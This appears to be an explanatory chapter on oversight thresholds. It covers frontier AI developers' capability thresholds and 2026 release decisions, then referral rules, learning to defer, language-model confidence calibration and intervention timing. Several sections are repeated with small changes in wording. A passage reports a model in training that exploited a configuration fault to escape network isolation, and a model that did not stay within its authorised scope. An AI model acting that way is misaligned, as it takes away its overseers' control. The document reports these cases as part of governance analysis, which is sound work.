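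Release affects the most people. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it later, but if the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and people may be able to remove the built-in safeguards. Publishing weights is the clearest example of a stage that needs a human decision beforehand, because it cannot be reversed.

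### How a capability threshold works

Leading developers have written rules for these stages based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a control threshold that applies to a whole model. Once tests show that the model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must either add protections or not proceed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At one such level, a model could fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. The company regularly runs "early warning evaluations" on its most powerful models. Each evaluation has an alert threshold set below the critical level, so that the alert should go off if the model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

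Where the alert has to sit depends on how fast models improve. If c is the critical score, g the fastest likely gain per month and t the number of months between tests, the alert threshold a has to satisfy:

a ≤ c − g × t

Suppose the critical score is 80, models gain up to 5 points a month and the company tests every three months. The alert must be set at 65 or lower. If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, the company has to lower the alert to 56, or test monthly and set it at 72. Google DeepMind provides for both adjustments. Real capabilities don't fit neatly on one scale, and a model could suddenly jump past both the alert and the critical score between two tests.

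When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan, with outside experts if necessary. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan, which may pause deployment or further development. For misuse risks, a model that has reached a critical level goes on general release only after a corporate body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate.

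Google DeepMind (2025) later revised these rules, narrowing its definitions to the most serious threats and adding explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it introduced a new kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some areas.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" must have them during development as well, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

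Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also linked capability thresholds to required safeguards. Until the company rewrote the policy in 2026, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the officer is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk by ensuring that the policy is well designed and carried out. Giving the job to an identifiable person is closer to final decision authority than Google DeepMind's list of bodies joined by "and/or".

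Developers' rules for these decisions are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises developers for relying on terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Some discretion can be useful, since a rigid rule could halt a harmless model because of one badly designed test. But xAI's framework leaves even more discretion, enough that almost any release could comply. According to the Future of Life Institute, it allows that the expected benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark, and doesn't explain how the company reaches its deployment decisions.

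Some thresholds for loss of control had no adequate response. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a level at which monitoring a model's written reasoning could no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The company listed future research as the mitigation for that level. If a model crossed such a threshold, the people in charge would know they had a problem but could do little except stop.

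### What happened to the rules in 2026

In February 2026, before any model had triggered the strictest form of its safety rules, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which is built around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. The earlier policy had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

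There is a serious argument for the change: if only the more careful developer stops, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the change makes the decision depend on the state of the race as well as on the model. Two evenly matched companies could each judge their own model too dangerous and still carry on because neither had a lead. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a milder clause of this kind. It said the company might adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than others that were already widely available and had caused no severe harm.

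On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the previous night, after several days of evaluations, that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had these capabilities before acting. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

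On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. By then the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

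On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover previously unknown vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. Two days later the company began releasing it. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), access started with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users within days, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

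OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical, but allow its release if the people in charge judge those safeguards sufficient. They had to make that judgment again in November, when OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws and also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, which makes the browser, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Withholding the model would have denied defenders a useful tool, while releasing it more widely could help attackers. People must make this choice, although a capability score can show when it arises.

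Two other decisions concerned models' behaviour more than their capabilities. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration fault to get around network isolation and gain limited internet access. ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. News broke later that month that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

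The shelving is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a developer's final authority over release can have a real effect, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch. It is weaker evidence for capability thresholds. A model can be well below a dangerous capability level and still ignore its instructions, so developers also need to test behaviour at each stage. OpenAI now requires safety cases with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

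### Who should make the decision

The people who make these decisions work for companies that lose money when they pause. Pay, investors and competition all give them reasons to release, and the company that applies a threshold can also rewrite it. These incentives don't make their decisions dishonest, and OpenAI's pauses went against its immediate commercial interest. But a few expensive decisions in a year of public alarm can't show what the same people would do in a quieter year, with an ambiguous test result and a rival's launch a week away.

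Outside evaluators are the usual remedy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, and protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The protocols matter because an evaluator who depends on the company for access may have reason to please it.

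Evaluators can't replace the person who decides. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, they provide oversight, which prevents harm only if someone acts on it. They may also be too slow. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests, and an outside body that needed a month would have finished after the designation. A company can also fairly object that outsiders may be too ready to impose a delay, since they aren't harmed if it proves unnecessary.

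The case for using outsiders is strongest for the narrower task of establishing whether a model has reached the threshold, because that question is largely factual and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Deciding whether to release the model requires weighing benefits against risks, and somebody has to be answerable for that judgment. A developer could let outside evaluators determine whether the model has reached the threshold, leave the release decision to a named executive, and require her to publish her reasons whenever she goes ahead despite an adverse finding. This wouldn't rule out a bad decision, but it would prevent the executive from quietly moving the threshold to justify one.

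Companies could adopt this voluntarily, but they could also drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge. Regulation has started to make developers' own rules more visible. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code also asks signatories to assign at least one member of their management body to support and monitor systemic risk management. A legislature would have to go further to give an outsider the power to block a release, and would have to decide who is accountable for the delay if the outsider is wrong.

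In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow set out an optimum rule for when a character-recognition machine should decline to classify a character. Researchers call the ability to decline a reject option. "Reject" here means that the machine gives no answer, not that it turns down a claimant.

Under Chow's rule, the machine declines a case when the probability that its best answer is correct falls below 1 minus the cost of declining, where an error costs 1. In the notation of the benefits office example, it declines when p > c/C. This is the basic rule with h = 0, because every declined case carries the same fixed cost regardless of who handles it next. If the probabilities are right, no other rule achieves the same error rate while declining fewer cases.

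Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a person eventually has to decide the rejected cases and may be worse at some of them than the model. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is unsure about tumours without pigment. With an ordinary reject option, it would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction.

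Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the result of the whole process. Training penalises the model for its own errors when it answers. When it passes a case on, the penalty depends on how badly the decision-maker does on that case. The model therefore learns where the decision-maker is weak and keeps more of those cases. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the decision-maker does equally well on every case.

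Tests of the method used simulated decision-makers, including one that was less accurate overall than the model because 30 per cent of its decisions about one group had been reversed. The best combinations of the two still outperformed either alone, since the model deferred mostly on the group where the decision-maker was reliable. In one dataset, on criminal defendants, the simulated decision-maker had data on whether each defendant later reoffended violently. No judge could have that information when deciding, so the experiment supports the method more than any claim about judges.

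Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if reviews are free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. This policy compares p with h in each case, and adding the cost of a review gives the basic rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring in the same form, as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount.

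To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag collect past cases with the correct answer and the expert's decision. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train one network to choose among them, rewarding deferral on cases the expert got right. This lets training focus on cases the expert is likely to get wrong. In a test on image recognition with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.1 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which trains two separate models and compares their confidence, reached 62.3 per cent.

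Another of their experiments used people's labels for images. Annotators were right about 95 per cent of the time on average, 97.8 per cent on horses and 91.0 per cent on cats. With c/C at 0.02, the referral threshold would be about 0.04 for horses and 0.11 for cats. Using a single average h would ignore this difference. The average may also be too low for the cases an office refers, because those are the hard ones and the reviewer's average may come mostly from easy ones.

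In that experiment, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 96.3 per cent of the time, against 95.1 per cent for the simpler method, but it sent 48 per cent of the images to people instead of 21 per cent. That is about 23 extra referrals for each error avoided. At €20 a review, avoiding an error would cost around €460, which is worth paying only if an error costs more than that.

These methods need a record of how each reviewer decided many past cases, but few offices have one, and staff change. Recent research tries to relax these assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary over time. Work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers missing expert decisions and controlling how the workload is distributed.

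Practical systems can be much simpler. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an AI sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers. The assistant passes doubtful cases from a fast model to a slower one and finally to a person. Its designers set the thresholds to meet a target error rate rather than training the system to defer. A company that uses a target error rate doesn't have to state how much a mistake costs, but its choice of target still implies a figure.

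### Using a language model's confidence as p

The basic rule assumes that someone knows p for each case. Many older classifiers output a probability with each answer, and the office can check how well these probabilities are calibrated, meaning how closely they match how often the system is right. If the program gives each of 1,000 deductions a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 50 should turn out to be wrong.

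With a language model, a developer can read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, where the provider exposes them, or can ask the model how confident it is. *LoMASA* cites evidence

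## Thresholds that send a case to a person

Suppose the benefits office's program also proposes monthly deductions to recover past overpayments. A wrong deduction hurts, but it is easier to undo than a stopped payment because the office can refund it, so an official doesn't need to approve every deduction in advance. The office can let the program make most deductions by itself and refer the doubtful ones to her, but it has to decide how doubtful a case must be before the program refers it.

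### The basic rule

The usual approach compares the expected cost of leaving a case to the program with the expected cost of a review. It uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that the program's decision is wrong
- C, the cost of a wrong decision
- c, the cost of one review
- h, here the probability that the reviewer's decision is wrong

If the program handles the case alone, the expected cost is pC. A review costs c, and the reviewer may still get the case wrong, which adds hC. Referral therefore pays when

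pC > c + hC

or, after dividing both sides by C,

p > c/C + h

Suppose a wrong deduction costs €1,000, counting the appeal and the claimant's hardship. A review costs €20, and the official gets 3 per cent of her cases wrong. The threshold is 20/1,000 + 0.03, or 5 per cent. A deduction with a 4 per cent chance of being wrong costs €40 on average if the program makes it and €50 if she reviews it, so the office should leave it to the program. At 8 per cent, the program's average cost rises to €80 while hers stays at €50, so the review is worth paying for.

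If the official is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.12, so a less accurate reviewer should get fewer cases.

Now suppose she copies the program's decisions. Her error rate then equals the program's (h = p), so a review costs c + pC, which is €20 more than letting the program decide, however high p is. For a list of 140 cases, the office would spend €2,800 on reviews that prevent no errors.

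Most reviewers probably fall between judging independently and copying the program. If a reviewer catches a share k of the program's errors and adds none of her own, h is (1 − k)p, and referral is worthwhile when p > c/(kC). With the same costs, the threshold is 0.04 if she catches half the errors and 0.20 if she catches a tenth. An office that overestimates k will set the threshold too low and refer many cases where review costs more than it saves.

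### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea began with character-recognition machines. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out an optimum rule for when such a machine should decline to classify a character. Researchers call this choice a reject option. "Reject" here means that the machine gives no answer, not that it turns down a claimant.

Under Chow's rule, the machine declines a case when the probability that its best answer is correct falls below 1 minus the cost of declining, where an error costs 1. In the benefits office's terms, it refers a case when p > c/C. This is the basic rule with h = 0, because every declined case carries the same fixed cost regardless of who handles it next. If the probabilities are right, no other rule achieves the same error rate while declining fewer cases.

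Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a person must then decide the rejected cases and may be worse at some of them than the machine. Their example is a melanoma detection model that is unsure about tumours without pigment. A model with an ordinary reject option would pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the uncertain model.

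Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the result of the whole process. Training penalises the model for its own errors when it answers, and for how badly the decision-maker does when it passes a case on. The model learns where the decision-maker is weak and keeps more of those cases. Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on every case.

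The experiments used simulated decision-makers. One was less accurate overall than the model because about 30 per cent of its decisions on one group had been reversed. The best combinations of the two still beat either alone, since the model deferred more on the group where the decision-maker was reliable. In one dataset, on criminal defendants, the simulated decision-maker knew whether each defendant had later reoffended violently. No judge could know that, so the experiment supports the method more than any claim about judges.

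*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed that, if reviews are free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert's probability of being right, h, is at least as high as the model's, p. Adding the cost of a review to this comparison gives the basic rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring in the same form, as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount.

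To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag collect past cases with the correct answer and the expert's decision. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train one network to choose among them, rewarding deferral on cases the expert got right. This lets the network specialise in cases where the expert needs help. In an image recognition test with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.1 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which trains two separate models and compares their confidence, reached 62.3 per cent.

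Another of their experiments used labels that people had given to images. The average annotator was right about 95 per cent of the time, but 97.8 per cent on horses and only 91.0 per cent on cats. With c/C at 0.02, the referral threshold would be about 0.04 for horses and 0.11 for cats. A threshold based on a single average h does not reflect these differences. It may also be too low, because an office refers the hard cases, while its reviewer's average may come mostly from easy ones.

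In that experiment, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 96.3 per cent of the time, against 95.1 per cent for the simpler method, but it referred 48 per cent of the images to people, compared with 21 per cent. That is about 23 extra referrals for each error avoided. At €20 a review, avoiding an error would cost around €460, which is worth paying if an error costs €1,000 but not if it costs €300.

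These methods need a record of how a particular reviewer decided many past cases. Few offices are likely to have one, and staff change. Recent research tries to relax these assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers varying experts, while work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers missing expert decisions and control over how work is distributed.

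Practical systems can be much simpler. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an AI sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers. The assistant passes doubtful cases from a fast model to a slower one, and then to a person. Its designers set the thresholds to meet a target error rate instead of training the system to defer. A company that uses a target error rate doesn't have to estimate what mistakes cost, but its choice of target still implies an estimate.

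### Using a language model's confidence as p

The basic rule assumes that someone knows p for each case. Many older classifiers output a probability with each answer, and the office can check whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. If the program gives 1,000 deductions a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 50 should be wrong.

A developer can estimate a language model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, where the provider exposes them, or by asking the model how confident it is. *LoMASA* cites evidence that the internal probabilities can be reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that confidence stated in words tends to be too high. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, offers a plausible reason for this overconfidence.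 A language model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether models act on their stated confidence. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored zero if it declined. The researchers told the models the penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91 per cent for a 10-point penalty and 99 per cent for a 100-point penalty. The models still answered almost every question, even when explicitly told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

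The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5 nano's normalised score rose from −0.688 to −0.004. A developer would therefore do better to put the threshold in ordinary software outside the model than to rely on an instruction to the model.

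But all ten scores were still below zero, so a model that declined every question would have done better. The models' stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work properly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave an average confidence of 89 per cent, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. These models date from 2025 or earlier and the questions were exceptionally hard, so a newer model could do much better on routine benefits cases, but the office would need to test this.

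A developer can correct a model's exaggerated confidence with a separate set of questions whose answers are known. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tried this with eleven small models on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. Platt scaling, a standard correction, worked well by the usual measure, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It cut that gap from 69 percentage points to 3 for the smallest Gemma model on the science questions.

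However, Platt scaling leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. If a model gives 90 per cent confidence for every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time, the correction lowers its confidence to 70 per cent every time. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the office still can't tell which answers to refer. Some of Shen's models came fairly close to this. One answered 89 per cent of the science questions correctly, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

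Shen also looked for thresholds with a statistical guarantee. The procedure counts a model's errors on 200 test questions and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be among the answers the model does not refer to a person. If no threshold keeps that figure within the permitted limit, the model must refer everything. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task had a threshold that met a limit of 20 per cent, and none had one that met 10 per cent. The small number of test questions is part of the reason, but small models' stated confidence looks like a poor basis for deciding which claimants get a human reviewer.

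### Two thresholds instead of one

A program that decides between two outcomes can be wrong in either direction, so it needs a lower and an upper threshold. Let q be the probability that a claimant was overpaid. The program's chance of being wrong is 1 − q if it deducts money from her payment and q if it leaves the payment alone. With a referral threshold of 0.05, it should leave the payment alone when q is below 0.05, make the deduction when q is above 0.95, and refer every case in between to a person.

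*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a program needs to establish only which side of a threshold a probability falls on, not its exact value. If the upper threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The office can therefore concentrate its calibration checks on cases near the two thresholds.

The band need not be symmetrical. Suppose a wrong deduction costs €1,000, failing to recover an overpayment costs €200, and a review costs €50, including the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Leaving the payment alone is then cheapest when 200q is below 50, which means q below 0.25. An automatic deduction still requires q above 0.95. The program can therefore decide in the claimant's favour over a range five times as wide as the range in which it can decide against her, which seems right when a wrong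 deduction costs five times as much as a missed overpayment.

An office could also let the program drop weak cases by itself but have a person decide every deduction. This would reduce the savings, but the office would never act against a claimant without a human decision.

### Thresholds on the action

A control threshold can also depend on what the system is about to do, however confident it is. An office might send a person every deduction above €500, every action it can't reverse, and every decision that affects where someone lives. These facts are usually easier to establish than p, and they stay the same if the model is overconfident.

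The basic rule already includes the amount at stake through C, but the amount has a limited effect on the threshold. With a €20 review and a 3 per cent reviewer error rate, the threshold is 0.23 when an error costs €100, 0.05 at €1,000 and 0.032 at €10,000. However high the cost of an error, the threshold never falls below the reviewer's error rate of 0.03. The rule would therefore never send this reviewer a case in which the program's chance of error is 2 per cent, even if millions are at stake.

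Many organisations would want to refer that case anyway, with good reason. The 2 per cent is an estimate, and a mistake in it matters more as the stakes rise. High stakes can also justify a better review. If a review by two officials costs €200 and is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, the threshold for a €100,000 error falls to 0.007.

*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, describes a grid of this kind that the financial industry is exploring. One axis is the AI system's autonomy, graded on four levels. The other is the system's use, graded by how directly it involves customers' or the firm's money and how much it could disturb the market. The report also notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent requires the user to confirm key actions that change the outside world.

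A system can combine thresholds on the action with thresholds on confidence. In intelligent mine dispatch systems, according to CAICT, the model gives a confidence level and the main factors behind its output, and the system then checks the output against a library of safety rules. An instruction that breaks a rule fails the check even if the model is 99 per cent confident. A confidence threshold is still useful because the rules cover only the dangers that people anticipated.

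A fixed threshold on individual amounts misses errors that fall below it, however many there are. If the office refers only deductions above €500 to a person, a faulty program can take €490 from each of 10,000 people without alerting anyone. A second threshold, on the total deducted each night, would catch this.

### How thresholds fail

Poor calibration does the most direct damage. Suppose the program reports a 2 per cent chance of error for each of 1,000 deductions, but the real figure is 8 per cent. Reviewing them all would cost €50,000, and the office expects errors to cost only €20,000, so it refers none of them. The errors actually cost €80,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The benefits office could, for example, set a stricter threshold for one-off payments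 if the program tends to misread them.

Good calibration can also deteriorate after launch. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between ambiguous cases and novel ones. A case is ambiguous if similar records have led to different outcomes, and a well-calibrated program will report a high p. A novel case lies in a region with "little or no training data" (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). If thousands of claimants start earning money through a new delivery app, the program may treat their income as ordinary wages and report a low p. The office therefore needs a separate test for cases unlike those in the training data.

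Shen's statistical guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same population as the test questions, and a threshold chosen for one task may not suit another. Weng (2025), in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, argues that a fixed threshold either restricts a system too much or stops protecting people once conditions change. Weng proposes adjusting the threshold continually, based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents.

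Even with a stable population, the office may never learn about the program's high-confidence errors, because those cases fall below the threshold for review. The lack of reported errors can then be mistaken for accuracy. Some claimants will appeal, but many won't. Weng suggests requiring a medical advice system to send a case to a doctor after every set number of answers, which would include some cases where the system reports no doubt.

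The office could do something similar by checking a random sample of unreferred deductions. Under the statistical method that Shen uses, if officials check 59 random cases and find no errors, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 per cent, they would need 299 cases without an error. The officials have to work out each case afresh, because if they only looked quickly at the program's reasoning, they would tend to accept its answer.

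A threshold can also treat groups unequally, even if the reviewer is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag tweets as hateful or offensive. The model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates. When they added a simulated reviewer with a gap of only 0.03 and used confidence to choose between the model and the reviewer for each tweet, the combined system's gap doubled to 0.449. With a different reviewer, who made more mistakes on tweets outside African-American English, it fell to 0.151.

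So fair reviewers don't guarantee that the combined process is fair. Referral could widen a gap between groups if, for example, the program is overconfident about one group, because fewer of that group's cases would reach a person and more of the program's errors on them would go through. The office has to measure each group's error rates on final decisions, after any referral. Madras and colleagues note that a developer can set separate thresholds for each group, though using a characteristic such as race to set them may be unlawful.

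Managers may also raise the threshold to shorten the queue. Suppose a manager raises it from 0.05 to 0.12 during a busy month, while a review still costs €20 and the official is still wrong 3 per cent of the time. Under the basic rule, 0.12 is correct only if a wrong deduction costs about €222. The manager has in effect cut the value of avoiding a mistake by more than three quarters, probably without realising it.

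Sometimes the change is justified. An overloaded reviewer may make more mistakes, and if her error rate has risen to 10 per cent, 0.12 is the right threshold. But hiring another reviewer might bring the error rate back down, and a manager who treats h as fixed will overlook that option. Weng would require anyone who adjusts a safety threshold to explain the reasons and submit them to outside scrutiny. The office could adopt a modest version of this by recording the values of C, c and h behind each new threshold, so that an auditor can see which of them changed.

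### Decisions that need a person at any p

On the cost rule, a review is worthwhile only if it reduces expected losses. On the view that someone facing a serious decision has a right to a hearing, some cases should go to a person however small p is. Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to this second view, because it depends on how a decision affects someone and makes no exception for highly accurate programs.

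Someone who favours the cost rule could reply that it can include the value of a hearing. Let D be the harm of deciding a case without one, even if the decision is correct. Referral then pays when

p > (c − D)/C + h

With the original figures and D set at €50, the threshold falls to zero, and a person reviews every case in which the program could be wrong. On this account, people who believe in a right to a hearing simply put a high value on D.

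They would probably not accept that description, because a right usually isn't supposed to lapse when it becomes more expensive to provide. If more expensive staff raise the cost of a review from €20 to €60, the threshold rises to 0.04, and claimants whose p now falls below it no longer get a hearing.

The right also has drawbacks. If the reviewer is less accurate than the program, like the doctor in the melanoma example, a hearing makes a wrong decision more likely. And if an office with enough staff for 200 proper reviews has to hold 1,000, each claimant gets a fifth of the time a proper review takes, and reviewers may sign off on the program's decisions without examining them.

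A claimant can tell a human reviewer things that no record contains, such as that her employer entered a payment under the wrong month. The program's p can't reflect facts outside its data, so even a cost-minded office has a reason to give her a hearing, provided that the reviewer asks about such facts.

An office could list the decisions that always need a person, including stopped payments, and apply the cost rule to the rest. It could also let any claimant facing a deduction ask for a person to review the case, whatever p is. That would cost far less than reviewing every case, but the claimants who most need help may be the least likely to ask.

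## The time a person needs to intervene

A threshold can send the right case to the right person and still achieve nothing if it reaches her too late. Her response has five parts: noticing the alert, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. Together they have to be shorter than the time the harm takes to become irreversible:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect < time to irreversible harm

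Suppose that at 9 a.m. the benefits program alerts the official that it has proposed stopping 140 payments, when it normally proposes stopping 20. The payment file goes to the bank at noon, which leaves 180 minutes to intervene. She reads the alert after 40 minutes and takes another 60 to discover that the program has misread a tax field. Only her manager may hold the file, and reaching him takes 30 minutes. He gives the order in 5 minutes, and the payment system takes another 30 to process it. The hold therefore takes effect after 165 minutes, 15 minutes before the file is due to go out.

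If the manager had been in a meeting for another 20 minutes, the file would have gone out. A quicker way of giving the order would save five minutes at most, while letting the official hold the file herself would save 30. An order given after 11:30 would not stop the file, so the intervention window closes then, not at noon. The last half-hour is easy to forget because by then everyone believes they have stopped the file.

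AI shortens the time before harm occurs, but people do not react any faster. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. When these steps take minutes or seconds instead of hours, a person may have little control, even if she formally keeps the final decision.

### How early the alert must come

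If the alert sounds only when a quantity reaches its limit, the quantity will pass the limit while the person responds. The alert therefore has to come earlier, and four numbers determine how much earlier:

- L, the limit
- r, how fast the quantity rises
- T, the total response time, from the alert until the action takes effect
- e, the most by which the reading may fall short of the true value

When the reading reaches the alert level S, the true value may already be S + e. It rises by another rT before the response takes effect. To stay within the limit, S + e + rT must be no more than L, so the latest safe alert level is

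S = L − rT − e

Suppose an AI agent that buys office supplies has a spending limit of €10,000 and spends €500 a minute. A person needs six minutes to stop it, in which time it spends another €3,000, and the spending report can be €1,000 behind. The alert must therefore come by the time reported spending reaches €6,000 (10,000 − 3,000 − 1,000). AI developers use the same reasoning when they set a capability alert below the dangerous level, but they allow for the months between tests instead of the minutes a person needs to respond.

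The reporting gap, e, can grow with the spending rate, r. A report that is €1,000 behind when the agent spends €500 a minute is two minutes late. If spending doubles to €1,000 a minute, the same delay leaves the report €2,000 behind, and the alert has to move to €2,000. An engineer who updated r but left e at €1,000 would set the alert at €3,000, and spending would exceed the limit by €1,000. At €1,250 a minute the formula gives zero, so no alert level would let this person protect the limit.

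An average response time is also a poor choice for T. If the usual response takes six minutes but one in ten takes 15, an alert at €6,000 will sometimes end with €14,500 spent. Setting T at 15 minutes would cover the slow responses, but the alert would then come at €1,500. The agent spends that much on almost any job, so people would soon stop taking the alert seriously.

It is better for software to slow the agent down when the alert sounds. If the software cuts spending to €100 a minute, the remaining €3,000 lasts 30 minutes instead of six. It can also stop the agent at a reading of €9,000 if nobody has answered by then. An automatic stop doesn't have to wait for a person to decide, so its threshold only has to allow for the late report.

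The formula assumes that the total rises fairly steadily. A single €5,000 order placed when the reading is €5,900 would take the total past the limit before anyone got an alert, so the agent also needs a cap on each payment.

### How many cases one reviewer can handle

Reviewers can run out of time even when no single case is urgent. Suppose an office refers 600 cases a day to four reviewers, each of whom has six hours for reviewing. They have 1,440 minutes between them, or 2.4 minutes a case. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the office needs

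600 × 12 / 360 = 20 reviewers

With four reviewers, it can properly review 120 cases a day. The other 480 either get a glance or join a queue. If they all join the queue, it will hold 2,400 cases after a five-day week, which would take the same four people 20 working days to review. If deductions start after a week regardless, even a careful reviewer will reach most of those claimants too late. Time in the queue counts as "noticing" in the sum above, even though the computer sent the case promptly.

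Even 20 reviewers would be too few in practice. They have no spare time, so if 700 cases arrive one day, the extra 100 stay in the queue until a quieter day. With two more reviewers, the office would handle 660 that day and clear the remaining 40 the next morning. It also needs cover for holidays and illness.

The official with 140 stopped payments and three hours has the same problem on a smaller scale. At 12 minutes each, she can review 15 before noon, and reviewing the whole list by then would take ten officials. An office that can't find that many should move the deadline or shorten the list. The referral formula in the previous section can identify which cases gain most from a review, but the office still needs enough staff time to review them.

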